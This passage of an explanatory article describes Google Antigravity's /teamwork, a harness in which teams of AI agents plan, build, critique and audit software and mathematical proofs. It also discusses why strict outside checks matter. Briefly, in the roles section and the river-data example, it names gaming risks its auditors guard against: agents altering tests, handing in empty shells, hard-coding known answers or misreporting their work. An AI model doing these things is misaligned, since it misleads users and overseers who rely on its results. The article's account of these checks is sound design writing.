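# Google Antigravity's /teamwork: teams of AI agents for science and engineering problems

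## What is /teamwork, and where did it come from?

/teamwork is a command in Google Antigravity, Google's platform for working with AI agents. A user types the command and describes a goal, and Antigravity starts a team of agents that work on it for hours or days. Some agents produce solutions and others try to find flaws in them. Google released the command in May 2026 as a research preview for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. Since then, Google has used it on open problems in mathematics and on large pieces of software, and in November 2026 made it more widely available.

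An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands), files and a browser. A model on its own can only answer with text. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes what Antigravity adds as a loop in which the agent looks at the project, decides on a step, takes it, checks the result and repeats until it finishes or needs the user. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and other agents to work with.

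/teamwork is part of the harness, not a model, and Google has run it on at least three models: Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, Gemini 3.7 Flash by the end of August and Gemini 4 Argon by November. If the teams solved harder problems in November than in May, it is hard to tell whether this was due to better models, better organisation of the agents, or both.

### The platform

Google launched Antigravity on November 18, 2025, alongside its model Gemini 3 (Smith, 2025). At that point it was a tool for programmers. Google (2025) introduced it on its developer blog as a "new agentic development platform", in which agents plan, carry out and verify tasks across a code editor, a terminal and a browser. Users could work in an ordinary code editor with AI help or in the Manager Surface, where they could start several agents, leave them running in separate workspaces and check on them occasionally. The agents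 produced task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which Google calls Artifacts, so that users would not have to scroll through raw logs. The preview was free for individuals. It ran on Windows, macOS and Linux and also supported models from Anthropic and OpenAI (TechBriefly, 2025).

With Antigravity 2.0, in May 2026, Google turned the manager into its own desktop app, which according to Copes has no code editor. The editor is still available as a separate product, and a third version runs in the terminal. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* explains that the terminal version uses the same harness as the desktop app and replaces Gemini CLI, an older Google tool that stopped working for individual users on June 18, 2026. The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* describes Gemini CLI's retirement as a sign of Google's priorities. Antigravity 2.0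 also included a developer kit for building custom agents.

The app is also no longer only for programmers. On first launch, Copes reports, users choose the kind of work they do, and "Science" is one of the options. Choosing it opens a layout that hides the terminal and the line-by-line code changes but keeps the same agents, models and customisations. In either layout, the user's files stay on their computer, but the app sends prompts and relevant code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the user picks a Claude model.

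### What a user asks of it

A slash command is a word starting with a slash that a user types into the message box to call up a particular function or way of working. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a page of Antigravity's documentation, listed 27 of them on November 11, 2026. Many are small conveniences, like /voice for dictation or /usage for checking how much of a quota remains. A few assign several agents to one job. /boost does so for a hard coding problem, and /swarm, still in preview, runs a group of named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board. /teamwork is the one Google uses for projects that last hours or days.

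The user gives /teamwork a goal. According to the preview's documentation, quoted by Desmack in *The /teamwork-preview slash command* on Google's developer forum, users could "simply define the high-level goal" while the platform handled errors, retries and coordination. The agent that receives the request starts other agents, called subagents, each responsible for one part of the task. One subagent, the Orchestrator, divides the project into parts and assigns them, but does none of them itself. For some kinds of task, Google has also written templates, called patterns, that set a team's roles, permissions, stages and fallback steps in advance.

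One reason to use a team is the amount of text a large job involves. Models read and write in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and a model's context window limits how many it can take into account at once. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)*, the post that launched the preview, gives figures for one large job, writing a simple operating system (Google, 2026). The job took 93 subagents, 15,314 calls to the model and over 2.6 billion tokens, including text the model reread from a cache, its output and its thinking. That averages roughly 170,000 tokens per call, the length of a long novel. Much of this is the same text being reread, but a single agent doing the whole job in one conversation would still run out of room in its context window. A team spreads the work over many context windows, and its agents use files to pass on what matters.

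The other difficulty is that no programmer is there to notice bad work when a team runs unattended for days. /teamwork therefore relies on tests outside the agents that can reject what they produce. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, lists test suites, simulators, proof checkers and hardware counters that measure speed. Google calls these "falsifiers", but it also uses the term for agents whose job is to refute a candidate solution, so a falsifier may be either a program or another AI model. In mathematics, the main outside check is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step of a proof by computer. Lean can only check proofs written in its own language, so a person or an agent must first translate the theorem and its proof into that language, a process mathematicians call formalisation.

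### From preview to wider release

The preview of /teamwork came out on May 19, 2026. Google said people had mostly used agents synchronously, with a human guiding and correcting them, because the models were not good enough to leave alone. It thought its new Gemini 3.5 models were good enough to work unsupervised, an approach it called "fire-and-forget". As a demonstration, Gemini 3.5 Flash built an operating system that could run a version of the game Doom, working from a single prompt without human corrections. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed to build one. Google also stressed that the teams ran on features available to every user of Antigravity 2.0, plus many thousands of lines of prompts.

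The operating system was weak evidence of what the tool could do for science, and Google more or less conceded this. Barebones operating systems are a common undergraduate project, with many public examples. The team's second demonstration, a light version of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, followed a famous published paper. Neither project required the agents to discover anything new. They did show that a team of agents could take a large project from a short description to a running program without a person stepping in.

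On June 4, Varun Mohan, Antigravity's lead (Schneider, 2026, *How agents are reshaping software engineering*), announced on X that Google had switched on /teamwork-preview "for all paid plans" after seeing users build projects with teams of more than 100 subagents (Mohan, 2026). He warned that the command "can consume lots of tokens".

Desmack, the forum user, tried the preview on a difficult reorganisation of code that splits a language model's work between two kinds of processor. Desmack reported that the team wrote about 50 files of notes, spent most of its time on tests and second-guessing, and made no meaningful progress, while Antigravity without the command completed the job from the same instructions. This is one person's account of one task in an early version, but it helps balance the launch post, whose examples Google chose itself.

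In a summary published on August 31, Google (2026) described Teamwork as a framework for teams of agents that "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days", and this time listed research first. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the teams had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They had also built a detailed simulator of a computer processor and contributed speed improvements to open-source libraries that other people maintain. These results are a large step from those in May. Nobody can look up the answer to an open problem, so the suspicion about the operating system, that the agents were reproducing something from their training data, has much less force here.

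Google then released a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on October 13. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, listed its intended users as scientists, developers, businesses and consumers. Two days later, Schoon (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*, reported that the model was available in Antigravity to AI Pro subscribers. Google had meanwhile started to pitch the whole platform to scientists. The same day, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, presented it as an "agentic science workbench" for finding antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes. On December 1, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, added tools for assembling datasets from scientific papers and verifying citations.

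The announcement that drew most attention to /teamwork came between those two, on November 13, when Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, published *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*. It collected recent results, and its introduction ended with "we are making these tools available externally". According to KIberblick, outside users could from then on run both /teamwork and the lighter /boost with Gemini 4 models, and Google promised more patterns in the following weeks.

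The November release made /teamwork more widely available and gave it stronger models, but neither it nor /boost was new, as KIberblick had reported. Paying subscribers had been running /teamwork-preview for up to six months. Google's documentation page *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* already described /boost on September 1, and its menu listed the preview of /teamwork. The documentation had dropped "-preview" from the name by November 11, before the announcement. It is hard to say how much the release widened access, because every paid plan had been eligible since June and KIberblick could not find out from Google which subscription the commands now require.

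### What Google says it is for

Mirrokni's post describes a narrower and more academic purpose for the tool than the launch post did. The tool is meant to help people and AI systems work together on open problems in mathematics, chemistry, systems software (software that other programs run on, such as operating systems) and machine-learning engineering. Mirrokni writes that human experts took part in all of the work.

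This is slightly at odds with what Google had written before. In May, Google emphasized a single prompt and no human guidance, and in August it called the teams "autonomous". The descriptions can all be true, since a team may run for days without intervention while experts choose the problem beforehand and judge the answer afterwards. But they give very different impressions of who did the work, so a reader of any one result has to ask what people contributed.

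The main results so far in mathematics and theoretical computer science are on the seven problems from August, which include Knuth's cycles conjecture, whose proof Lean has verified, and questions about optimisation and compressing language models. In software, the teams finished translating Zircon, an operating system kernel, from C++ into Rust, and rewrote the video decoder libgav1, which now runs faster than the original. They also built the processor simulator and improved two open-source libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash.

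## How does a team of agents plan and carry out a project?

A /teamwork project starts with the user and an agent agreeing on what the team should deliver. The team then plans the work, does it, looks for faults in it and audits the result before telling the user it has finished. Each agent has a role, which consists mostly of written instructions and limits on what the agent may do. Different roles can use the same model. In Google's operating-system demonstration, the roles ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the agent that wrote a piece of code and the agent that reviewed it were the same model with different instructions.

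Google described the first version of the team in its May launch post. *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes a later version with a more formal start and some new roles.

Suppose a group monitoring rivers has twenty years of water levels from 40 gauges, in three file formats. The group wants a program that merges the records and marks readings taken while a gauge was faulty.

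### Agreeing on the job

According to Leiphone, the main agent, the one the user types to, first agrees with the user on the goal, the scope, what the team must deliver and the conditions for accepting it. These go into a written brief that the user can review. Once the user confirms the brief, an agent called the Sentinel hands the project to the Orchestrator and work begins.

The river group's brief might require the program to read all three formats, leave the original files untouched, and agree with the group's staff on at least 190 of 200 readings that they have already judged by hand. The last condition is the most useful because the agents can test it at any time without asking anybody. If the brief only asked for a program that marks faulty readings "sensibly", the team would have to decide for itself what that meant, and it would probably judge its own program to be sensible.

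The preview handled this less formally. The Sentinel's job was to turn the user's request into something structured, and Google promised in its documentation that a high-level goal was enough. In the launch post, Google admitted that complex software projects always start from a somewhat vague specification, and that some problems only become obvious once the work is under way. A brief helps with the vagueness because it shows the user how the agent has understood the request before the team spends two days on it. It helps much less with problems that nobody could have foreseen. If the river group's gauges turn out to have a kind of fault that none of the 200 examples shows, the team has to make a judgement that the brief does not cover.

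### The roles

Google's May description lists seven roles. Leiphone's account adds a Challenger and a Success Auditor, and gives some of the original seven different work.

| Role | Google, May 2026 | Leiphone, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Takes the request, starts the Orchestrator and supervises the project as a whole. Writes no code, analyses no logs and makes no technical decisions | Hands the agreed project to the Orchestrator |
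| Orchestrator | Divides the project into milestones, starts other agents and combines their reports. Never writes code or runs builds | Sets milestones and dependencies and assigns the work |
| Explorer | Studies the requirements and earlier logs and writes a strategy. Never writes code | Does research with read-only access |
| Worker | Writes the code, builds it and runs tests | Carries out the work. May not alter tests or hand in an empty shell |
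| Reviewer | Checks the Worker's changes for sound design, edge cases and fit with the rest of the program | Absent |
| Critic | Stress-tests the solution and looks for gaps in the tests | Checks the reasoning and the implementation |
| Challenger | Absent | Looks for counterexamples and defects in unusual cases |
| Auditor | Investigates whether the solution is genuine and robust | Checks the records of what the agents did |
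| Success Auditor | Absent | Tests the finished product from end to end |

Judging by the two lists, the Critic seems to have taken over the Reviewer's job, and the Challenger now has the Critic's old job of attacking the solution, though Leiphone may have just left the Reviewer out. The Auditor checks whether the agents did what they reported doing, while the new Success Auditor checks whether the finished product meets the brief. A team could honestly complete every step of its plan and still produce something that doesn't meet the brief.

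The managers have the strictest limits. Google does not explain each limit, but the context window is a likely reason. If an Orchestrator stopped to fix a bug, code and error messages would fill its context window and leave less room for the plan. The Sentinel sees even less of the work, so even on the third day, thousands of lines of logs should not crowd the user's request out of its context.

Another reason to have separate agents do the work and check it is that models are biased when they judge their own output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trio of orchestrator, worker and critic that teams at different organisations arrived at independently, and calls it a de facto standard. Google's team is a more elaborate version, with two managers instead of one and several kinds of critic.

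Adding more critics does not always improve the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says a critic can fail by passing bad work or by blocking good work. If work has to satisfy a Critic, a Challenger and two auditors, a mistake is less likely to get past all of them, but good work is more likely to be rejected by at least one. Desmack, the forum user whose team spent most of its time on tests and second-guessing, may have run into this second problem. Agents running on the same model may also miss the same mistakes, and adding more of these agents does not fix that.

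### From plan to finished program

Once the Orchestrator has the brief, it divides the project into milestones and works out how they depend on one another. Leiphone treats these dependencies as the central difficulty of long projects. A change to one module's interface (the form in which it passes data to other modules) can affect several modules that depend on it. In mathematics, one new lemma can change the route of an entire proof. If each agent produced its own piece and a main agent combined them only at the end, the project could easily become inconsistent partway through.

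The invented river project needs three readers, one for each file format, then a step that merges their output, then a fault detector. The readers do not depend on each other, so three Workers can write them at the same time. But all three readers must produce the same columns in the same units, so the Orchestrator has to settle these before any Worker starts.

It first sends an Explorer, which can read the files but not change anything. The Explorer finds that one format records local time, so its timestamps jump by an hour twice a year when the clocks change. It writes a strategy for converting all times to a single standard, and the Orchestrator passes the strategy to the Workers along with the agreed columns and units.

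The Workers finish their readers and run their tests. The Critic reviews the code and finds that one reader gives water levels in centimetres while the other two use metres. The Challenger makes up a file for the autumn night when the clocks go back, so that half past one occurs twice, and finds that the program discards one of the two readings. They report both faults to the Orchestrator, which assigns a Worker to fix them. Work on the fault detector should wait until this is done, because a missing hour and a level that is suddenly a hundred times too high would both look like broken gauges.

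When the Orchestrator concludes that every milestone is complete, Google's design requires a final audit before the Sentinel may tell the user, here the river group, that the program is ready. The Auditor checks, among other things, that the group's detector actually examines the readings and does not just contain a list of the 200 known answers. The Success Auditor runs the whole program on the archive and compares the results with the brief.

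### Keeping a run going for days

The river project might take an afternoon. Larger projects involve more work than fits in any single agent's context window, and much of /teamwork is designed to handle this. In the operating-system run, the average subagent made about 165 calls to the model, roughly one percent of the total, and whatever it learned could be lost when it ended unless it wrote it down.

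The agents keep a structured record of the project in workspace files, where the next agent can read it. The record covers the goal, the plan, progress so far, dependencies and verification results. Leiphone calls it a key part of the design that agents hand each other this record instead of a full chat history.

A chat history would be more complete, but the next agent would have to read every false start to learn the project's current state. A project file is much shorter, but it contains only what some agent thought worth recording. If the Explorer in the river project noticed that one gauge had moved upstream in 2011 and did not record this, a fault detector written two days later might mark every reading since the move as faulty.

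Each agent gets only the files and tools that its task requires, which according to KIberblick is meant to stop agents from losing track of their work over several days. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026), a blog post about building software with Antigravity's ordinary subagents, gives more everyday reasons for dividing work. An agent with an isolated job can change less of the project, it uses fewer tokens because it does not process the full context, and several such agents can work in parallel. The post also concedes that this approach carries a "tax", which is clearly large in /teamwork because, although a narrow task reduces each agent's token use, a team may contain dozens of agents.

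The Orchestrator has to follow the entire project, so it cannot keep its task narrow. Google's system instead replaces it from time to time. The Orchestrator counts the subagents it has started, and when the count reaches a limit, which Google does not give, it writes its complete state into handoff files, stops its own background tasks and starts a successor with the same goals and permissions. The successor reads the files and carries on, and the old Orchestrator shuts down. The count is presumably a rough measure of how full the context window is, since the Orchestrator has to read a report from each subagent.

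Agents can also get stuck, for example when a program never finishes compiling or an agent repeats the same step endlessly. In a simple design, one stuck agent could hold up all the others that need its results. To prevent this, the subagents write to progress files as they work, and a scheduled job checks these files at regular intervals. If a file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel ends the stuck agent and restarts it. The Sentinel can do this without interpreting the agent's work because it only needs the time of the file's last update.

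This works well for an agent that has frozen. It is less clear how it would help with an agent that keeps working without making progress, because that agent can keep updating its progress file. Desmack described the preview team as "spinning", which a timestamp would not show. To catch that kind of failure, the team depends on the Orchestrator noticing that a milestone is taking too long, or on the user checking the work.

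Desmack also complained about the files. The run left them all, including briefings and progress files, in the project's main directory, and Desmack asked for a separate folder and a more compact format than Markdown, the lightly formatted text that the agents used. The request for a folder seems reasonable. But some of what Desmack called "exhaust" was probably the team's memory, and a team that wrote much less would have trouble replacing its Orchestrator or restarting a stuck agent. Markdown may use extra tokens, as Desmack argued, but it also lets a person open the files and read the team's account of its work.

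Some interruptions come from outside the team. In the preview, the agents ran on the user's computer, which had to stay awake for the whole project, and were subject to the permissions the user had set. If the user's quota ran out before the project was finished, the team stopped. Google said the team would pick up where it had left off if the user bought more credits and typed "Continue".

### Patterns for different kinds of work

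The river project suits several Workers because its three readers hardly affect each other. In a job whose parts all affect each other, the same Workers would interfere with each other's work. Google's patterns are meant to match the team's organisation to the job. Leiphone reports that a pattern also sets what the team must deliver at each stage. The framework chooses a pattern for the task, and the Orchestrator then runs the project within it.

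This arrangement lets Google change the roles without rewriting how the Orchestrator manages a project, and vice versa. Google may well need to make such changes, since in May it was already asking whether more intelligent models would force it to rethink the whole orchestration.

The Long Proof pattern is for mathematical proofs, and Google has announced another pattern, Rewrite, for moving large programs from one language to another. Leiphone briefly describes two patterns for other programming. Distributed Coding is for engineering work that spans many files, and Iterative Coding is for changing tightly coupled code, where an edit in one place forces edits in others.

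The experience of Cognition, which develops coding agents commercially, helps explain the reason for having both. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that agents writing code in parallel make many small choices without announcing them, for example about style or how to handle unusual cases. Each choice may be sensible, but together they can conflict and make the product fragile. In the river project, one Worker might record a missing reading as a blank and another might record it as zero. Either would work on its own, but if their work were merged, a gauge losing power could be mistaken for the river running dry.

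By April 2026, Yan had softened a position taken ten months earlier, that most people should not build multi-agent systems at all. Yan had seen some of these systems work in practice, mainly ones in which several agents contributed ideas but the writing was done in a single sequence. Swarms of agents writing in parallel had still not caught on much.

KIberblick reports that Google came to a similar view while developing /boost. The company reviewed old runs and found that tightly coupled code came out better when agents implemented and revised it in successive steps than when they divided it up and worked in parallel. Iterative Coding appears to apply the same lesson in /teamwork. It would suit the river group's fault detector, because a new rule for spotting a jammed sensor could easily change which readings the existing rules should catch.

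Distributed Coding seems to rest on the assumption that Yan's problem is manageable when the parts are separate enough. If the Orchestrator decides in advance what each module must accept and return, the Workers have fewer choices to make on their own. But it cannot decide everything in advance, and nobody would think to specify how to write a missing reading until it had gone wrong once. So a lot depends on how well the framework judges whether a job will divide cleanly, which is hard to tell from a short description and which even experienced programmers get wrong.

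### The alternative without a manager

In /teamwork, the Orchestrator makes the plan, assigns the work and receives the reports. Google's description of Antigravity's /swarm command mentions named agents with a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work, but no manager like the Orchestrator. /swarm therefore also separates doing the work from checking it, but its agents seem to do more of the planning among themselves.

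If an agent in the river project discovered the problem with local time, in /teamwork the discovery would go into a report, and the Orchestrator would decide which Workers needed to know about it. This takes an extra step, and if the Orchestrator failed to see why the discovery mattered, the other Workers might never learn of it. In a swarm, the agent could post the discovery on the board, where the agents writing the other two readers would see it directly.

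The board also has drawbacks. Every agent that follows it uses part of its context window on messages that may have nothing to do with its task, which /teamwork's narrow assignments are meant to avoid. The board may also make it less clear who should act on a message. If the agent that posts about local time assumes that the merging step will handle the conversion, and the agent writing the merging step assumes that the reader has already done it, the program will be off by an hour for half of every year.

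## How does a team search for a long proof?

For mathematical proofs, /teamwork has the Long Proof pattern, which Google Research first built as a separate harness named Stellar Colosseum. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and prints shortened versions of its agents' instructions. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), whose team used the harness, reports that some of the harness's collaborative features are still internal to Google.

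A long proof is harder to divide than most programs. The river group's team could tell early that it needed three readers and a fault detector, but at the start of a research problem nobody knows the parts, because they depend on which approach will work. Mistakes also do more damage. If page 3 contains a false claim, the next forty pages may follow from it correctly and still be worthless. In Long Proof, the agents therefore put a lot of effort into choosing an approach before any of them writes the proof itself.

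In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
prove(problem):
    store = empty;  draft = none;  faults = none
    repeat
        repeat
            strategies = write many, using store, draft and faults
            strategy   = merge(strategies)
            add new lemmas, dead ends, references and observations to store
        until the readiness gate lets the strategy through

        plan = split the strategy into sections; note which sections each one needs
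        for every section whose needs are met, in parallel
            repeat
                section = merge(many attempts at this section)
            until a local reviewer accepts the section

        draft  = join the sections
        faults = review the whole draft
        while there are faults but the strategy still looks sound
            draft  = revise the faulty sections or the plan
            faults = review the whole draft
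    until there are no faults
    return draft

merge(candidates):
    give each candidate to a falsifier and attach the falsifier's report
    while more than one candidate is left
        write a smaller set of new candidates, each by an agent that has
            read a random few of the old ones together with their reports
        give each new candidate to a falsifier and attach the report
    return the last candidate, with any objections that are still open
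```

The falsifiers here are agents, not outside programs.

This invented example applies the steps to a theorem that is easy to prove without them: for every whole number n, n²(n² − 1) is a multiple of 12. The expression equals 12 for n = 2, 72 for n = 3, and 240 for n = 4.

### Proposing strategies and attacking them

Many agents, called explorers, start on the problem in parallel. Each writes a strategy card, a short description of how a proof might go. The explorer must give one main route and at most two backups, identify the first serious obstacle, and separate what it has proved from what it suspects.

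Suppose one explorer notices that n²(n² − 1) is n times the product of n − 1, n and n + 1. Three consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so the expression is a multiple of 6. It is also a multiple of 2. The explorer concludes that it must be a multiple of 12, because 2 × 6 = 12.

The theorem is true, and so are both facts about 2 and 6, but the last step is wrong. Testing values of n would never reveal the error, because every value gives a multiple of 12. A falsifier has a better chance because its instructions direct it to the weakest central claims in the strategy. Here the weakest is the unstated rule that any multiple of both 2 and 6 is a multiple of 12, which is false for the number 6.

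The falsifier may not rewrite or defend the strategy, but it may name the smallest change that would save a claim, in this case requiring that the two divisors have no common factor. It then judges whether the route survives, needs repair, should be rejected or is false. To call the route false, it needs a valid argument or a repeatable test. Under the instructions, a crash in a program written to test a claim counts as missing evidence, not a counterexample.

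Working in parallel makes agents less likely to copy one another's early mistakes. If one agent wrote a strategy and the others built on it, the error about 2 and 6 could end up in everything they produced. In the first round, explorers start from the problem without seeing each other's cards, and the harness varies their instructions, tools and assumed approaches. They can still make the same mistake independently. A popular wrong strategy would then win a vote, but a falsifier needs only one counterexample to reject it.

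This depends on how well the falsifier can find them. Lin and colleagues warn that a clean report may only mean that the tests were weak. In their open-problem research, explorers and falsifiers also used the same base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they probably shared some blind spots.

Refuting a claim can also help the people working on a problem. In the project on the Boolean function conjecture, a problem in information theory, the harness found counterexamples to a more general version of the conjecture, which ruled out proving the conjecture through that version. Google's researchers took the counterexamples to a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* credits that group with the overall strategy of the proof.

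### Merging rival strategies

In the invented example, a second explorer treats even and odd numbers separately. If n is even, n² is a multiple of 4. If n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is a multiple of 4. The falsifier objects that this only proves divisibility by 4, while the theorem is about divisibility by 12.

Neither strategy works, but Long Proof keeps both, with the objections attached, and gives them to another agent, the aggregator. The aggregator must write one new strategy card, and its instructions forbid averaging the old ones or simply choosing among them. It can take from the first card the fact that the expression is a multiple of 6, and therefore of 3, and from the second the fact that it is a multiple of 4. The falsifier's correction explains that these facts can be combined because 3 and 4 have no common factor. The new strategy is sound, and all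 of it comes from the failed strategies and the criticism of them.

With dozens of strategies, a single aggregator would have too much to read, so the harness merges them in levels. In one standard setup, 32 explorers write cards. Sixteen aggregators then each read five cards chosen at random and write a new one. Eight more aggregators do the same with those 16 cards, and another five do the same with the resulting eight. A last agent reads all five remaining cards and writes the final one. Each new card gets its own falsifier. One pass produces 62 cards and at least about as many reports. For open problems, Google sometimes started with just over 100 explorers.

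The random groups overlap, so more than one aggregator can read a good idea. If m aggregators each read k of n cards, a card has mk/n readers on average. At the first level that is 16 × 5 / 32, or 2.5. But the chance that nobody reads a particular card is (27/32)¹⁶, or about 6.6%, so on average about two of the original 32 strategies are lost because no aggregator reads them.

An unusual idea can also be lost after an agent has read it. If 25 explorers propose variants of one approach and one proposes something different, most aggregators will read mainly about the popular approach. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest grouping similar strategies first, then developing each group separately. They had tried this only in preliminary, unsystematic runs.

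There is fairly good evidence that the method as a whole helps. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 research-level proof tasks in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems by itself and 54.0% with the harness, as judged by an automated grader. The comparison does not separate the effect of the falsifiers or the random groups from the effect of running the model many more times.

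### Splitting the proof into sections

Before the team starts writing, another agent, the readiness gate, decides whether the strategy is firm enough. The gate can approve a strategy with hard steps still open if each has a precise statement and a plausible way to prove it, and it can give each one its own section. If solving an open step might force the team to change its approach, the gate sends the strategy back for more exploration.

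The strategy based on 2 and 6 should fail at the gate because the whole argument depends on a faulty step. The one based on 3 and 4 should pass even if nobody has worked out the case of odd n yet, since that case might take some effort but would not change the plan.

The decomposer, the agent that makes the plan, then splits the strategy into subproblems and lists which earlier ones each may use. For the invented theorem, the result might be:

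| Section | What it must prove | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n²(n² − 1) is a multiple of 3 | Nothing |
| 2 | n²(n² − 1) is a multiple of 4 | Nothing |
| 3 | Any multiple of both 3 and 4 is a multiple of 12 | Nothing |
| 4 | The theorem | 1, 2 and 3 |

This is a dependency graph in the form of a table. Sections 1 to 3 can run at the same time, while section 4 has to wait. (A real decomposer should not cut anything this finely, since its instructions tell it to avoid tiny bookkeeping steps.)

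How much time this saves depends on the problem. Lin and colleagues print only one graph, for a task from the programming-contest site Codeforces. It has five parts. The second, third and fourth each build on the one before, and the fifth depends on all four, so no two parts could run in parallel.

Even then, splitting the work helps, because a long proof may not fit in a single answer from a model, and agents that try to squeeze it in tend to leave out details. Google has used the harness to produce a 75-page draft, which would be very hard to get from one response.

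Each section can go through its own merging process, which usually starts with 16 attempts and narrows them to eight, then five, then one. At each stage, agents read several rival solutions along with criticisms of them, then write a better one instead of picking a winner. They may repair a small flaw, combine compatible parts or report that two solutions contradict each other.

A local reviewer then compares the finished section with its assignment and with the sections it relies on. If the solution to section 2 covered only even n, the reviewer would reject it. The solvers would try again using the failed version and the review, while sections 1 and 3 would stay unchanged.

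Local retries work less well if the assignment itself is wrong. If the gate had let the first strategy through, section 3 would have required a proof that any multiple of both 2 and 6 is a multiple of 12. That claim is false, so it cannot be proved, and a local retry cannot change the assignment. Lin and colleagues propose letting the team split a subproblem or change the sections around it after repeated failures.

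### Reading the proof as a whole

Sections that pass their own reviews can still fail to form a valid proof together, so an early mistake can surface many steps later. One section may use a symbol differently from another, or rely on an earlier result under conditions that result didn't cover. If the plan had limited section 1 to positive n, a correct solution would pass that section's review, but the finished proof would still leave out the negative numbers.

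A global verifier therefore reads the completed proof against the original problem. Several agents review it independently, and aggregators merge their reviews, again without a vote. One specific fatal error is enough to reject the proof, even if only one reviewer finds it. The final review identifies the section each fault came from, or both sections if the problem lies between them, so the team knows where to start repairs. The team revises the proof if the strategy still seems workable and otherwise returns to exploration.

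The agents do all of this in ordinary mathematical prose. They can use results from programs or formal checks when they have them, but a draft can pass the whole procedure without any of it being verified in Lean.

### Keeping what failed attempts taught

A rejected draft goes to the next round in full, with the verifier's objections attached. A curator agent also reads the strategies and the falsifiers' reports, and records lemmas, failed approaches, useful literature and other observations in the harness's shared store. For each failed approach, it notes exactly where the attempt went wrong and under what conditions a variant might still work.

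In the invented example, an entry containing only "divisibility by 2 and 6: failed" might lead later agents to avoid divisibility arguments altogether. It would be more useful to record that the rule fails because 2 and 6 have a common factor, but holds for divisors without one, and to keep the correct proof that the expression is a multiple of 6.

Google's best example of the store in use is a run on Paul Erdős's problem about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. An OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's conjecture in 2026. Google then gave its harness the same problem, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. The store carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts through 15 rounds of exploration, after which the agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central ideas as OpenAI's solution. The result is impressive, but it comes from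 a single run, and Lin and colleagues do not compare it with a run without the store.

From the second round on, explorers can all read the same entries in the shared store, so one false lemma could mislead all of them. This brings back some of the risk that using independent explorers was supposed to remove. Danus, another proof-searching system, admits only claims that a verifier has approved. Lin and colleagues don't describe such a condition for their store, though its entries keep their sources and caveats.

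Records of failure can be wrong too. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a different multi-agent system in which three verifiers, running on Gemini, GPT and Claude, reviewed a false proof. The first two rejected it on mathematical grounds. The third gave no judgement because the service running the model returned an error, but the system recorded this as a rejection, so the stored result looked unanimous. This did little harm because the proof was false, but the same fault could have put a good idea on the list of dead ends if the proof had been correct. Google's curator requires a record of the exact point of failure, which should make this mistake less likely because a connection error has no faulty step to record.

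## How are the agents' results checked?

Long Proof's reviewers are AI models, so a proof can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. Google's teams also use outside checks when they can: Lean, test suites, simulators and hardware counters. Each of these catches some kinds of mistakes but misses others. The missed mistakes matter more as a team makes more attempts, because most attempts at a hard problem fail and the team relies on the check to identify the ones that succeeded.

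### Why a large team needs a strict check

If 30 agents work on a problem independently and each has a 5% chance of solving it, the chance that all fail is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 79%. This is the basic argument for running many agents in parallel.

The team still has to recognise the right answer. On average, 1.5 of the 30 attempts are right and 28.5 are wrong. Suppose the check accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. It then accepts an average of 1.5 right answers and 0.57 wrong ones, so over many such projects about 72% of the accepted answers are right.

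If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass the check, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. Extra agents make the team more likely to find a right answer, but they do not make an accepted answer more trustworthy.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Accepted answers that are right, if 2% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 0.1% pass |
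|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 79% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 14% | 20% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 78% | 20% | 83% |

A check that works well enough on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. If a problem is ten times as hard, using ten times as many agents brings the chance of a success back to 78%, but with the weaker check, four out of five accepted answers are now wrong.

The 79% is also correct only if the attempts fail independently, which is doubtful for agents running on the same model. Suppose the model always fails on half of all problems, and each attempt at the other half has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or about 48%, and no number of agents could raise it above 50%. If all 30 agents made the same attempt, the chance would be 5%, the same as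 for one agent.

When the model does fall into the trap, all 30 answers are wrong. A check that passes 2% of wrong answers would still accept at least one of them about 45% of the time, assuming the check's mistakes are independent. The user would then receive a wrong answer that had passed the check.

Adding a different kind of check can help a lot. If two checks each pass 2% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.04% of wrong answers pass both. In the original example, this raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 72% to 99%. A second reviewer running on the same model would help less.

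### Lean

Lean verifies every step of a proof, so it accepts almost no wrong proofs, whether they come from a careful mathematician or from an agent that has already made hundreds of guesses. This makes it a close to ideal check for parallel search.
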